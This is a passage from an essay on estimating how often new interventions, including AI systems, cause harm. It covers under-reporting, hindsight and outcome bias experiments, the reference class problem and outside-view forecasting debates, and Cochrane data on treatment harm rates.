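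Incomplete reporting also makes trends hard to interpret. According to *Why are there deadly drugs?*, the number of serious drug reactions reported to the US Food and Drug Administration rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, far faster than the number of prescriptions. Drugs may have become more dangerous, but if people had gone from reporting 6% of reactions to reporting 16%, the number of reports would have risen as much with no change in harm.

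These percentages apply to single reactions, and a dangerous drug usually causes more than one. Suppose each reaction has a 6% chance of being reported, independently of the others. A drug that injures ten people then has a 54% chance of producing no reports, and a drug that injures 100 people has a 0.2% chance. Under-reporting can therefore hide most injuries without hiding most of the drugs that cause many of them. Someone still has to connect the reports with the drug, and the six or so reports from 100 injuries will make the problem look small.

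### Settlements and unpublished data

Lawsuits helped to document the harm thalidomide caused, but they can also keep a harm out of the record if the company pays the victim to stay silent. Those involved know what happened, but nobody else can count it. We don't know how many harms go unrecorded this way, because the agreements are meant to keep them secret.

There is better evidence on data that companies and researchers hold but don't publish. Wise (2016), in *Side effects are under-reported in peer reviewed journals*, reports on a review that compared published articles with unpublished documents about the same trials, including drug companies' own study reports. In the median comparison, 46% of the published documents contained information on adverse events, compared with 95% of the unpublished ones. *Why are there deadly drugs?* describes documented incidents in which drug companies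 disguised the nature of the reactions they reported to regulators, so these reactions entered the record under a milder description.

AI accidents can have the same problem. The company that runs a system usually holds the logs of what the system did, so an injured user may be unable to prove what happened without the company's help.

### Interventions stopped in testing

Testing removes some dangerous interventions before they reach the public, so the ones in general use are those left after this screening. The removed interventions include drug candidates that fail in trials and school programs that districts drop after bad pilots.

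Suppose developers propose 1,000 interventions, of which 200 would do harm, and testing stops 160 of the harmful ones and none of the others. That leaves 840 in use, of which 40 are harmful. The harm rate is 4.8% among interventions in use but 20% among those proposed.

The right rate for a new AI system depends on how strict its screening is, as with the American and West German lists of drugs. If a company releases a system with little testing, the risk is closer to 20%, and a comparison with established drugs or programs would make it look about four times safer than it is.

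### Too few harms, but too large a share

In the previous section's example of 1,000 interventions, the record held 25 of the 50 harmful cases and about 10 of the 950 harmless ones. That record makes harm look far too common, at 72% instead of 5%, and it also leaves out half of the harmful interventions.

If harmful cases are more likely than harmless ones to be recorded, but not certain to be, the record will overstate the share of cases that are harmful and still miss some harms. These two errors can vary separately. The recorded share depends on the ratio of the two recording probabilities, while the number of missing harms depends only on the probability for harmful cases. In the table below, the ratio is always 50.

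| Harmful cases recorded | Harmless cases recorded | Harmful share of the record | Harmful cases missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 50 (100%) | 19 of 950 (2%) | 72% | 0 |
| 25 of 50 (50%) | about 10 of 950 (1%) | 72% | 25 |
| 3 of 50 (6%) | about 1 of 950 (0.12%) | 72% | 47 |

Better reporting of harm would correct the count of harmful cases, but it would not make their estimated share of all cases more accurate unless people also recorded more of the harmless ones.

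The share is the figure most likely to mislead someone deciding whether to approve a new AI product. They want to know how likely the product is to do harm, and if they judge by the cases they have heard of, they will be far too pessimistic. An insurer or hospital budgeting for AI accidents needs the number of harms. If it relies on recorded cases, it will set aside too little money, and in the second row of the table it would cover only half of the harmful systems.

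Dividing the recorded harms by all interventions, recorded or not, makes the estimate too low instead of too high. In the second row, this gives 25 out of 1,000, or 2.5%, which is half the true rate. A company makes the same kind of error when it divides the accidents reported to it by the total number of conversations its chatbot has held, because it counts every conversation but hears about only some of the accidents. The same 25 cases can thus support a harm rate of 72% or 2.5%, depending on the denominator. If harmful cases are at least as likely to be recorded as harmless ones, the true rate lies somewhere between these figures.

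Neither calculation works for harms that nobody notices, because zero reports multiplied by any correction factor is still zero. An AI tutor or companion that left its users slightly worse off after ten years could have excellent reviews and no reported accidents, much like Cabot's program. Finding that kind of harm would require following both users and a control group for years. A catastrophe that killed every observer would also leave no record, and no trial could safely test for it.

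## How knowing the outcome changes the reading of a case

Nearly everyone who reads a recorded case already knows how it ended. This knowledge leads to two errors. Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge a known outcome as more predictable than it was. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result, even when the reader knows what the chances were beforehand. Suppose a patient dies in surgery. A reader who concludes that the surgeon should have foreseen the death may be showing hindsight bias. A reader who accepts that the risk was only 8%, but thinks worse of the decision to operate because the patient died, is showing outcome bias.

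### Experiments on hindsight bias

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes the experiments that started this line of research. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group learned nothing more. Fischhoff told each of four other groups that a different outcome had happened, so three of these groups received a false report. All the students then gave a probability for each of the four possible outcomes.

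In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. For example, students who did not know the outcome gave the British a 34% chance of victory, while those who had heard that the British won gave them 57%. On average, hearing that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds students gave it. Doubling the odds would make an accident that looked 10% likely beforehand look about 18% likely.

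Learning an outcome can be a good reason to revise a probability, because it may teach us something about wars of that kind. Fischhoff therefore asked other students to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely than students who had not been told it. When students had to guess the answers of people who did not know the outcome, the difference was 8.7 points.

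Attempts to repeat these results have had mixed success. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome, with 890 participants, and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it in a preregistered study of 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with an effect of only 0.12 standard deviations across all comparisons. The other failure, by Pinto (2024), also looked at depressive symptoms and may overlap with Seda's study. Hindsight bias is probably real, since Chen and colleagues also replicated a related experiment from 1977, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. But its size varies too much to correct an estimate by subtracting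 10.8 points.

### Experiments on outcome bias

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) separated outcome bias from hindsight bias by telling people the odds. In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. Twenty students rated the thinking behind this decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the man died.

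Across seven such pairs of cases, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points. Baron and Hershey afterwards asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but had still rated the successful decisions higher.

Each student saw both versions of every case, and many remembered and repeated their earlier answers, which probably reduced the effect. In a preregistered replication, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) showed each of 692 people only one version of the heart case. The effect was at least 0.77 standard deviations. It was still 0.64 among people who said that outcomes should not count.

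Judging a decision by its result is sometimes reasonable. Baron and Hershey argue that if all we know is that a space shuttle has crashed, a bad decision is a sensible first guess, because the people in charge may have known things we don't. Judging by the result becomes a bias when the reader has all the relevant information the decision maker had.

Knowing the outcome also affects specialists' judgments. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991), 112 anesthesiologists reviewed 21 cases in which a patient had been injured. Caplan and colleagues wrote a second version of each case that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Each reviewer saw only one version of a case (Cooper, *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*). Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered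 the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28.

Some of the anesthesiologists may have inferred from a permanent injury that the case description had left out mistakes. That would be a sensible inference in ordinary practice, but it was wrong here because the care was identical in both versions.

### Judging a precaution before and after a flood

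In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) studied how people judge a safety precaution by having 76 Stanford students listen to evidence about a drawbridge that might trap ice and debris and flood the land upstream. Hiring a bridge operator for the winter would cost the city $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1,000,000 of damage, so the operator was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. This threshold follows American judge Learned Hand's negligence test, which requires a precaution if it costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability.

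Of the 25 students who acted as a planning committee before any flood, 6 (24%) wanted to hire the operator. The other 51 acted as jurors after a flood and heard nearly the same evidence, and 29 of them (57%) held the city liable for not hiring the operator.

The probability estimates differed much less. The averages that Kamin and Rachlinski report imply a mean estimate of about 9% before the flood and 13% after it. But the 10% threshold lay between these figures, so a four-point change was enough to reverse many verdicts. The setting may also have contributed, because a trial encourages people to assign blame more than a committee hearing does.

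### Accidents that look avoidable

A researcher who classifies past accidents as foreseeable or unforeseeable, or as negligent or blameless, makes the same kind of yes-or-no judgment as the jurors. A small bias can therefore put many cases in the wrong category.

Suppose reviewers who did not know the outcomes would find negligence in 40 of 100 accidents. If knowing the outcomes adds 30 percentage points, about as much as the severity of the injury did among the anesthesiologists, reviewers who know them will find negligence in 70. Readers may then conclude that a careful AI company would avoid 70 of these accidents and suffer the other 30. If care prevents only the 40 that really involved negligence, the company would suffer 60, twice as many as readers expect.

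Court verdicts are also an unreliable basis for coding cases. *Looking Backward and Forward* (2016) discusses the earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed about 300 people. In 2012 a court sentenced a group of scientists and a former official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public. An appeals court later acquitted the scientists. A researcher relying on the verdicts would have recorded the scientists' conduct as negligent after the first ruling but not after the appeal.

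### Warnings that came true

Engineers repeatedly warned against launching Challenger, and now that we know the outcome, it can seem obvious that somebody should have listened. Studying disasters can show what share of harms were preceded by a warning, but a forecaster who hears a warning about a new AI system needs to know what share of warnings were followed by harm. These two shares can be very different, as an invented example of 1,000 new products shows.

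| | Harm | No harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 16 | 384 | 400 |
| No warning | 4 | 596 | 600 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

There had been a warning about 16 of the 20 harmful products, or 80%. But only 16 of the 400 products with a warning did harm, or 4%. If W stands for a warning and H for harm, Bayes' rule connects the two figures:

P(H | W) = P(W | H) × P(H) / P(W) = 0.80 × 0.02 / 0.40 = 0.04.

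These warnings were still useful, because products with a warning were six times as likely to do harm as products without one. If the harm would cost $1,000,000, a 4% chance of it justifies spending up to $40,000 on a precaution. Someone who mistook the 80% for the chance of harm would be willing to spend up to $800,000.

A historian who studies only disasters sees only the "Harm" column. That column would look the same if there had been 20 warnings in total and 80% of them had come true. The historian could tell these situations apart only by looking for failed warnings, which people have little reason to remember. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the warning signs before Pearl Harbor. She wrote that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event, but "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings" beforehand.

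Even the share of harms preceded by a warning may be exaggerated. After a disaster, investigators search old memos and emails more thoroughly than anyone searches the files of harmless products, and a vague doubt can start to look like a clear warning.

On the other hand, 4% may be too low for a warning that everyone ignores, because some warnings prevent the harm they predict. Suppose 100 of the 384 products that had a warning and did no harm would have done harm if nobody had acted on the warning. The chance of harm after an ignored warning would then be 116 out of 400, or 29%. Other warnings concern harms that are still in dispute, which is one reason researchers have reexamined 88 alleged false alarms.

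### One cause out of many

Fischhoff also asked students how relevant each detail of the Gurkha passage was. One detail was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who had heard that the British won rated its relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who had heard that the Gurkhas won rated it at 4.11. Both groups had read the same facts but built different explanations from them. Fischhoff compares this to solving a maze backwards, which can hide the places where someone starting at the entrance might have got lost.

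A writer who wants lessons about AI can easily reduce a disaster to a single cause that AI companies share, such as a rushed schedule. Suppose an accident required five independent conditions, each of which holds in half of all projects. About 3% of projects would meet all five. If rushing is one of the five, about 6% of rushed projects would meet them all. A reader who remembers only that the managers rushed and a rocket exploded will probably expect a much higher chance of an accident.

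A simple story about what caused an accident can also make people overlook other dangers. If they think rushing causes disasters, they may trust a slow and careful company whose system could fail for an unrelated reason. They would then overestimate the chance that a past accident will happen again and underestimate the chance of a different one.

### Which way the errors push the estimate

When past harms look avoidable in hindsight, people expect to avoid AI accidents and underestimate how many will happen. Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) warns that, in the extreme, a "seemingly surprise-free past" could lead to a future full of surprises. Hindsight can also make past warnings look prescient, and people then give current warnings about AI too much weight and overestimate the risk.

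Knowing the outcome can bias a risk estimate in either direction, depending on how the estimate is made. Someone who counts past accidents but leaves out those that look avoidable in hindsight will tend to estimate too low, while someone who relies on current warnings will tend to estimate too high if they remember mainly the past warnings that came true.

People sometimes find an outcome less foreseeable once they know it. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants remembered their expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been, but rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had before it happened. People who respond to an accident this way may decide that nobody could have prevented it, and so underestimate how much safety work can help.

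### Remedies

Telling people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, according to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*. Kamin and Rachlinski tried a stronger warning with half of their jurors. The judge reminded them about hindsight and asked them to think of all the ways events could have gone differently. Of these jurors, 56% held the city liable, compared with 58% of the others. Each group had only about 25 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, but it gives no reason to expect one.

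Writing down alternative outcomes seems to work better than imagining them. Kamin and Rachlinski note that in the successful studies, people had to give reasons why something else might have happened or list facts that supported other outcomes. This reduced the bias but did not remove it. Before judging whether the harm was foreseeable, someone coding an accident could likewise write down several ways the same project might have ended harmlessly.

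Asking for two separate probabilities, one with hindsight and one without, may also help. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who gave the hindsight figure first put the probability of the actual outcome at about 59% on average. When asked for the foresight figure, they lowered it to 49%, close to what people estimate without knowing the outcome. This is more encouraging than Fischhoff's original result, where asking people to ignore the outcome made little difference.

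Hiding the outcome from the coders is more reliable. One researcher removes it from each file and mixes the accidents with similar projects that did no harm. The coders judge how risky each project looked and whether its precautions were adequate before anyone matches their answers to the outcomes. The experiments support this method indirectly, since they show how much judgments change when people learn the outcome or when the outcome is more severe.

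Blind coding would be hard to apply to a case as famous as Challenger, because coders would recognize it. Removing the final paragraph of an accident report is not enough either. *I knew it all along*, a dissertation, finds that authors' hindsight bias distorts what they write and can increase their readers' bias. Coders should therefore work from documents written before the accident. More than one coder should judge each case, because experts often disagree about the same file. In one study that Cooper describes, pairs of reviewers agreed only slightly about the quality of care when the injury was temporary.

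People can write down their forecasts of future accidents, which is more reliable than trying to remember them afterward. In a study that Fischhoff describes, people estimated the chances of various events just before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Weeks or months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the events they believed had happened, and lower ones to the events they believed had not.

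Recording a forecast may not stop the result from feeling obvious afterwards. *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?* (Blank, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) studied 351 researchers who presented posters at conferences. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* reports that the study found essentially no correlation (−0.01) between registering a study in advance and how expected its results seemed later. But a written forecast is useful even if its author misremembers it, because other people can compare it with what happened.

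A public register could require every warning about AI to name the system, the harm, a deadline and a probability. It should also record whether anyone acted on the warning, so that warnings that prevented accidents do not count as false alarms. The register and a list of all released systems and the harm they did would together provide the data for all four cells of the table, including warnings that nobody would otherwise remember.

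## Why no single class of past cases is the right one

A new case belongs to many classes of past cases, and the frequency of harm differs between them, so even a complete record of past harms does not give one base rate for the new case. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

### One case in many classes

The English logician John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Every person or event has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. Venn imagined that living in Madeira harmed nine out of ten English people but helped nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both statistics can be correct, but they don't settle whether John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis, should move there, because neither measures how English people with tuberculosis fare in Madeira.

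The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach later proposed using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. If we know the death rate of 50-year-olds and that of 50-year-olds with tuberculosis, we should use the second figure for a patient who belongs to both classes. This rule works when one class lies inside the other. It doesn't tell us which class to use for John Smith, because some English people don't have tuberculosis and some people with tuberculosis aren't English. It also doesn't specify how many cases a statistic needs to be reliable.

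*Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) discusses a similar puzzle. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid. The crowd includes ten Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if we class him with the whole crowd, 10% with the Scouts and 33% with the Canadians.

In this version, we can work out from the figures that Alfred bought a ticket. If he had not, the nine Scouts and two Canadians who paid would be 11 different people, but only 10 people paid. Using several classes together can reveal more than using one, although real records rarely overlap in a way that allows this kind of deduction.

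Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the main theories of probability face versions of the reference class problem. Many philosophers had seen it as a defect of only one theory, frequentism, which defines probability as a frequency within a class. But someone who thinks of probability as a degree of belief must still decide which statistics should guide that belief. Some versions of the rival theories avoid the problem, but Hájek thinks they do so by putting so few limits on our beliefs that they no longer help us decide anything.

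Hájek's solution is to treat every probability as conditional. "The chance of harm, given that this is a medical device" and "the chance of harm, given that this is software" are then correct answers to different questions. But Hájek concedes that this does not tell us which answer to act on. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) similarly argues that the difficulty is deciding which objective considerations should constrain our beliefs, however we interpret probability.

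Consider an AI program that reads chest X-rays and advises doctors whether a patient has pneumonia. It belongs to at least four classes.

| Class | What it has in common with the program | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Used on sick people, under medical regulation | Most devices do not learn from data |
| Software products | One bug can affect every user at once | Most software cannot injure anyone |
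| New technologies | Users have little experience with it | Includes both bicycles and nuclear reactors |
| Automated advisers | People may trust bad advice or ignore good advice | Bad advice about a route or a loan does different damage |

Record-keepers also count different outcomes as harm in different classes. A device regulator may record injuries, while a software company logs crashes and outages. One class can therefore have a higher base rate than another because it is more dangerous, or only because its record-keepers counted more things as harm.

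### Narrow classes and wide ones

Suppose the record contains eight earlier X-ray programs, one of which did harm, and 800 medical devices of all kinds, 40 of which did. The narrow class gives a rate of 12.5%, but with so few members the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 53%. The wide class gives 5%, with an interval of roughly 4% to 7%. The second interval is misleadingly narrow because it allows for chance but not for the possibility that X-ray programs are more dangerous than wheelchairs and thermometers.

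Statisticians divide the expected squared error of an estimate into two parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance.

An estimate from a wide class tends to have more bias because the class's members differ from the new case, while an estimate from a narrow class has more variance because the class has few members. If the true rate for X-ray programs were 10%, an estimate from eight of them would typically be off by about 11 percentage points (the square root of 0.1 × 0.9 / 8), while the estimate from all medical devices would be off by only about 5. We would need about 35 X-ray programs before the narrow class gave the more accurate estimate. But if the true rate were 30%, eight programs would be enough, because their estimate would be off by about 16 points and the wide class's by 25. We can't do this calculation for a real case, because it requires the rate we are trying to find.

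The same trade-off appears in construction. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles on forecasting from past projects. In one of these, a study of 52 projects, matching on more properties made the forecasts more accurate but less reliable, because fewer projects were left in the class.

Forecasters can also combine the classes. They might treat the 5% from all medical devices as if it were one harmful case in 20, then add the eight X-ray programs. That gives two harmful cases in 28, or about 7%. The weight of 20 is a judgment about how relevant medical devices in general are to X-ray programs. A weight of 200 would give about 5%, and a weight of 2 would give 11%.

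### The case for the outside view

In the 1970s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team in Israel writing a school textbook. The team expected to finish in about two years. Kahneman asked one member, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had done. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years to finish the textbook.

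Fox had made the same two-year forecast as everyone else, even though he knew about the other teams. Kahneman called a forecast based on the plan and the details of the case an inside view, and one based on the results of similar cases an outside view. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) argued that people tend to treat each problem as unique and so neglect the statistics of the past. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman called the accuracy of Fox's figures "surely a fluke" and claimed only that a properly chosen class shows roughly where the answer lies.

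Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, described the first practical use of a formal version, reference class forecasting, to predict the costs of large transport projects. The planner picks a class of finished projects, collects their results, and guesses where the new project will fall among them. The planner then judges how well such guesses have matched results in the past and moves the guess toward the class average:

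forecast = average + r × (guess − average),

where r is the correlation between past guesses and results. Suppose rail projects have cost 40% more than planned on average, and a planner expects a new line to cost only 10% more. If r is 0.2, the forecast is 34%. If past guesses were worthless, r is zero and the forecast is the class average.

The UK government's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* reports that this has been a standard method for British transport projects since 2004. Most of the comparisons that Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed favored it. In China, for example, researchers built a class of 30 long bridges and used it to adjust the cost estimates for the Hangzhou Bay Bridge, which brought them closer to the actual figure.

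The exceptions show when the method works. It did well for large chemical projects that resembled one another, but not for assorted smaller ones. For Turkish public buildings, it gave the best forecasts until the design was complete, after which methods that used the building's details did better. A study of road projects in Iceland found no urgent need for the method because existing forecasts were already fairly accurate. In a study of 57 dams financed by the World Bank, the method would have stopped some dams that lost money but also some that were worth building, with no overall economic gain.

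Some critics doubt the method's explanation for cost overruns. According to the review, Love and colleagues attribute most overruns to complexity and honest error rather than optimism. If they are right, adjusting a forecast for past overruns may still improve it, but planners won't learn from the adjustment what to fix.

Even with good data, the estimate depends heavily on the class chosen. Average cost overruns across 25 types of project range from 1% to 238%. They are 73% for information technology and 157% for the Olympic Games. Someone planning a $100 million computer system for the Olympics could therefore expect to pay $173 million or $257 million, depending on the class. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), by Flyvbjerg and others, describes choosing the class as both art and science, and finding projects with valid data as the hardest part of the work.

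Flyvbjerg thinks the outside view helps most with projects that an organization or region has never tried before. These projects are new only to the people planning them, so a city building its first metro can look up dozens of other metros. This advice may not carry over to a new kind of AI system, because its maker may have no equally close cases to consult.

### Reference class tennis

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, accepts the outside view for cases like student homework. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), he discusses Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, as they said they usually did. Predicting the next essay from earlier ones is like predicting the next ball from a barrel after seeing many others drawn from it.

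Yudkowsky objects that people forecast from a class of past cases when nobody knows whether the new case belongs with them. His example was AI that improves itself. A LessWrong user classed the idea with beliefs that a new world is coming, which had supposedly never come true. The economist Robin Hanson compared it with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which began a period of faster growth. Hanson extrapolated from these that the next economy would double in size every one to two weeks. Yudkowsky offered a third class, containing the origin of life and the origin of human design, in which the past was a very poor guide to what came next.

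Yudkowsky uses the term "reference class tennis" for arguments in which each side answers the other's reference class with a different one, and no rule decides between them. Whatever happens, someone can say afterwards that it resembled their class all along. He would rather reason from causes and accept weak, vague predictions.

Yudkowsky also complained that people shout "Outside view!" to end a discussion, as if any further argument about the details were an excuse. Hanson replied that he had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's arguments and had never tried to stop them. He thought inside and outside views differ by degree. Outside views rely on features whose usefulness is widely known, while inside views rely on longer chains of inference from less familiar concepts. He suggested comparing how well each concept had worked in the past, including Yudkowsky's "intelligence" and "self-improving".

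Hanson's reply answers the complaint about ending discussions, but it does not show that four growth spurts over hundreds of millions of years are similar enough to form one reference class. The causal reasoning Yudkowsky prefers also needs evidence. Kahneman's textbook team, too, had a detailed account of how it would finish in two years. A causal argument deserves more trust if similar arguments have led to correct predictions before, and checking this requires a reference class of arguments.

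Part of the trouble is that people use the term "outside view" for many different things. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, proposed in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that people stop using it. He had heard people apply it to trend extrapolation, deference to experts, gut feelings about what is likely, and the suspicion that an idea sounds too much like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. The experiments on homework and the data on railways support the use of reference classes, but people treat them as support for the other methods too.

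Kokotajlo asked people to name the method they were using rather than give up reference classes. He wanted them to call a comparison an analogy if it rested on few cases or loose similarities. A reviewer on LessWrong objected that people misuse many good terms, such as "truth" and "entropy", and suggested asking speakers what they mean. Kokotajlo called this sensible but stood by his stronger proposal. Another reader found the distinction useful for separating arguments based on patterns from those based on mechanisms. Either policy would help in estimating accident risk, provided that anyone who says "on the outside view, the risk is 5%" also names the cases behind that figure.

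Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, objects to most analogies for AI risk because people choose them to suit a conclusion. One analogy compares training an AI to raising a chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but can attack its owner as an adult. Barnett asks why people don't compare it to raising a golden retriever instead. He accepts that the analogy can illustrate a possible danger, but thinks it gives no reason to consider the danger likely. To estimate a base rate, a researcher would have to look for all the relevant cases, including those in which the animal is friendly.

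Barnett would replace most analogies with detailed arguments about how AI systems work. One reply was that such arguments often contain hidden comparisons. Calling a forecast a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends, for instance, assumes that the future will resemble the recent past in the ways that matter. Readers can at least see and dispute an explicit analogy. Another suggestion was to present each analogy with a rival, such as the chimpanzee with the retriever, and explain why one fits better, so that readers can at least see the choice.

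### How two models can correct each other

For some predictions, data can settle the dispute. Roth and Tolbert show that if two models disagree about many people, we can use those disagreements to improve at least one of the models.

Suppose a hospital has two models that predict which patients will return within 12 weeks. Both are right on average for men, for women and for every age group the hospital has checked, but they often disagree about individual patients. The hospital picks out the 600 patients for whom the first model gives a clearly higher risk than the second. The models' average predictions for this group are 20% and 10%. The hospital then counts how many of these patients returned. Whatever the result, at least one model must be wrong by five points or more, because the two predictions are ten points apart.

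If 72 of the 600 returned, the actual rate is 12%, and the first model was eight points too high. The hospital subtracts eight points from that model's predictions for these patients, which reduces its squared error. The hospital then does the same with the patients for whom the second model gives the higher risk, and repeats the process with any disagreements that remain.

More generally, suppose the models differ by more than ε for at least a share ε of patients. If those patients are split by which model gives the higher risk, at least one of the two groups contains at least ε/2 of all patients. In that group, at least one model is off by more than ε/2 on average. Correcting that model for that group lowers its squared error by at least a fixed amount, and squared error can't fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually end. In Roth and Tolbert's numerical example, it takes about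 800 rounds and 34,000 records to bring two fairly good models within five points of each other for 95% of people.

The method requires counting outcomes in the disputed group, and an unprecedented case has no such group. Suppose a developer estimates the risk from the first AI system of its kind at 5% based on medical devices and 20% based on automated advisers. The developer can't look up 600 similar launches to see which figure is closer. Launching the system would yield only one outcome. If it did no harm, that would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate, because the chance of no harm was 95% under one estimate and 80% under the other.

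Roth and Tolbert say that their method does not solve the problem for individuals. Even after the models agree about 95% of patients, a particular patient may be among the other 5%, or both models may be wrong about that person. The makers of the X-ray program could use the method to improve its diagnoses, since it makes thousands of them. They could not use it to find out whether releasing the program will do more harm than they expect, because that would require outcomes from many comparable releases.

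### Choosing a class that others can check

A forecaster who cannot find the one right class can still make cheating and self-deception harder, most importantly by choosing classes before looking up their harm rates. If five plausible classes have rates of 1%, 3%, 5%, 12% and 20%, a company that sees the figures first can give respectable reasons for the 1% class, and its critics can do the same for the 20% class. When the rates are already well known, someone with no stake in the result could choose the classes.

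The forecaster should also write a membership rule that lets two people compile the same list independently. They could not do this with "technologies like AI", but they could with "all software that a given regulator cleared for reading medical images between 2015 and 2020", and their list would include programs that nobody has heard of since. The rule must not mention outcomes, because that would reintroduce selection effects. A class of "reckless innovations", for example, will probably consist of innovations that people called reckless after they failed.

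Whether two cases are similar should depend on what caused the outcome, as with Boeing's comparison between the 737 MAX and a military tanker. An X-ray program cannot disrupt a child's development before birth, so thalidomide's chemistry is no help in estimating the program's risk. But thalidomide reached many countries before anyone understood its dangers, and a program that thousands of hospitals adopt at once could share that problem. An X-ray program may also fail because a new hospital's scanners differ from the ones that produced its training images. Other software that depends on data from one place could have the same weakness, even outside medicine.

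The philosopher Wesley Salmon held that a reference class should be homogeneous, meaning that no further division would change the rate. Roth and Tolbert point out that nobody can verify this with a finite amount of data, because there are too many possible divisions. But a forecaster can test the obvious ones. If imaging programs that hospitals tested locally did harm in 2% of cases and the others did harm in 15%, the overall average is a poor estimate for a program whose testing history we know.

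Finally, the forecaster should report the rates from several defensible classes, using the same outcome definition for each. Sometimes they all lead to the same decision. If an accident would cost $1,000,000 and a precaution that would prevent it costs $50,000, the precaution is worth buying whenever the risk is above 5%. Rates of 6%, 12% and 20% would all justify buying it. If the rates are 2%, 6% and 20%, the decision depends on the choice of class, and the forecaster should say so instead of averaging them. The true risk could also lie outside the whole range, since the cases in every class might lack the feature that makes the new system dangerous or safe.

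## Rates of harm in medicine

Researchers have counted harm more thoroughly in medicine than in most other kinds of intervention, but the rates they report vary. Two large studies, one of all kinds of treatment and one of new American drugs, give harm rates of 1.4%, 8.1%, 22% and 32%. Each rate is correct for what it measures, so someone looking for a medical base rate to apply to AI could honestly quote any of them.

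### Treatments in Cochrane reviews

Cochrane publishes systematic reviews, which collect and assess the studies of a treatment. Howick, Koletsi and colleagues (2022), in *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective*, listed all 6,928 Cochrane reviews of interventions published between January 2008 and March 2021 and drew a random 35% from each of Cochrane's specialist groups. They kept treatments that studies had compared with a placebo, no treatment or usual care, if the reviewers had graded the quality of the evidence. That left 1,567 treatments. About half were drugs, and the rest included operations, diets, exercise and psychological therapies.

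Of the treatments, 87 (5.6%) passed a strict test of benefit, which required high-quality evidence, a statistically significant improvement in the main outcome and a favorable verdict from the reviewers. Most of the others failed for lack of high-quality evidence, so they may still be useful.

The reviews gave figures on harm for 577 of the 1,567 treatments (36.8%), and 127 of these showed statistically significant harm. That is 8.1% of all the treatments, but 22% of those with figures.

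The 8.1% is the share of all treatments in these reviews that have documented harm, and it counts the 990 treatments without figures as harmless. The 22% is the share among treatments with reported figures, and it applies to all treatments only if the other 990 are equally dangerous. The overall rate is 8.1% if none of the 990 would have shown harm, and 71% if all of them would have.

The 990 probably differ from the rest, because reviewers reported harm much more often for drugs than for talking therapies.

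| Type of treatment | Treatments | With figures on harm | Significant harm | Share of all | Share of those with figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 820 | 431 | 107 | 13% | 25% |
| Surgery | 100 | 45 | 10 | 10% | 22% |
| Behavioral and psychological | 247 | 28 | 3 | 1% | 11% |

Drugs look about 11 times as likely to do harm as psychological treatments if we divide by all treatments, but only a little over twice as likely if we divide by those with data on harm. Much of the apparent safety of psychological treatments is therefore due to missing data. If treatments without data did harm as often as those of the same type with data, the overall rate would be about 18%. This estimate is rough because it rests on very few cases for some types.

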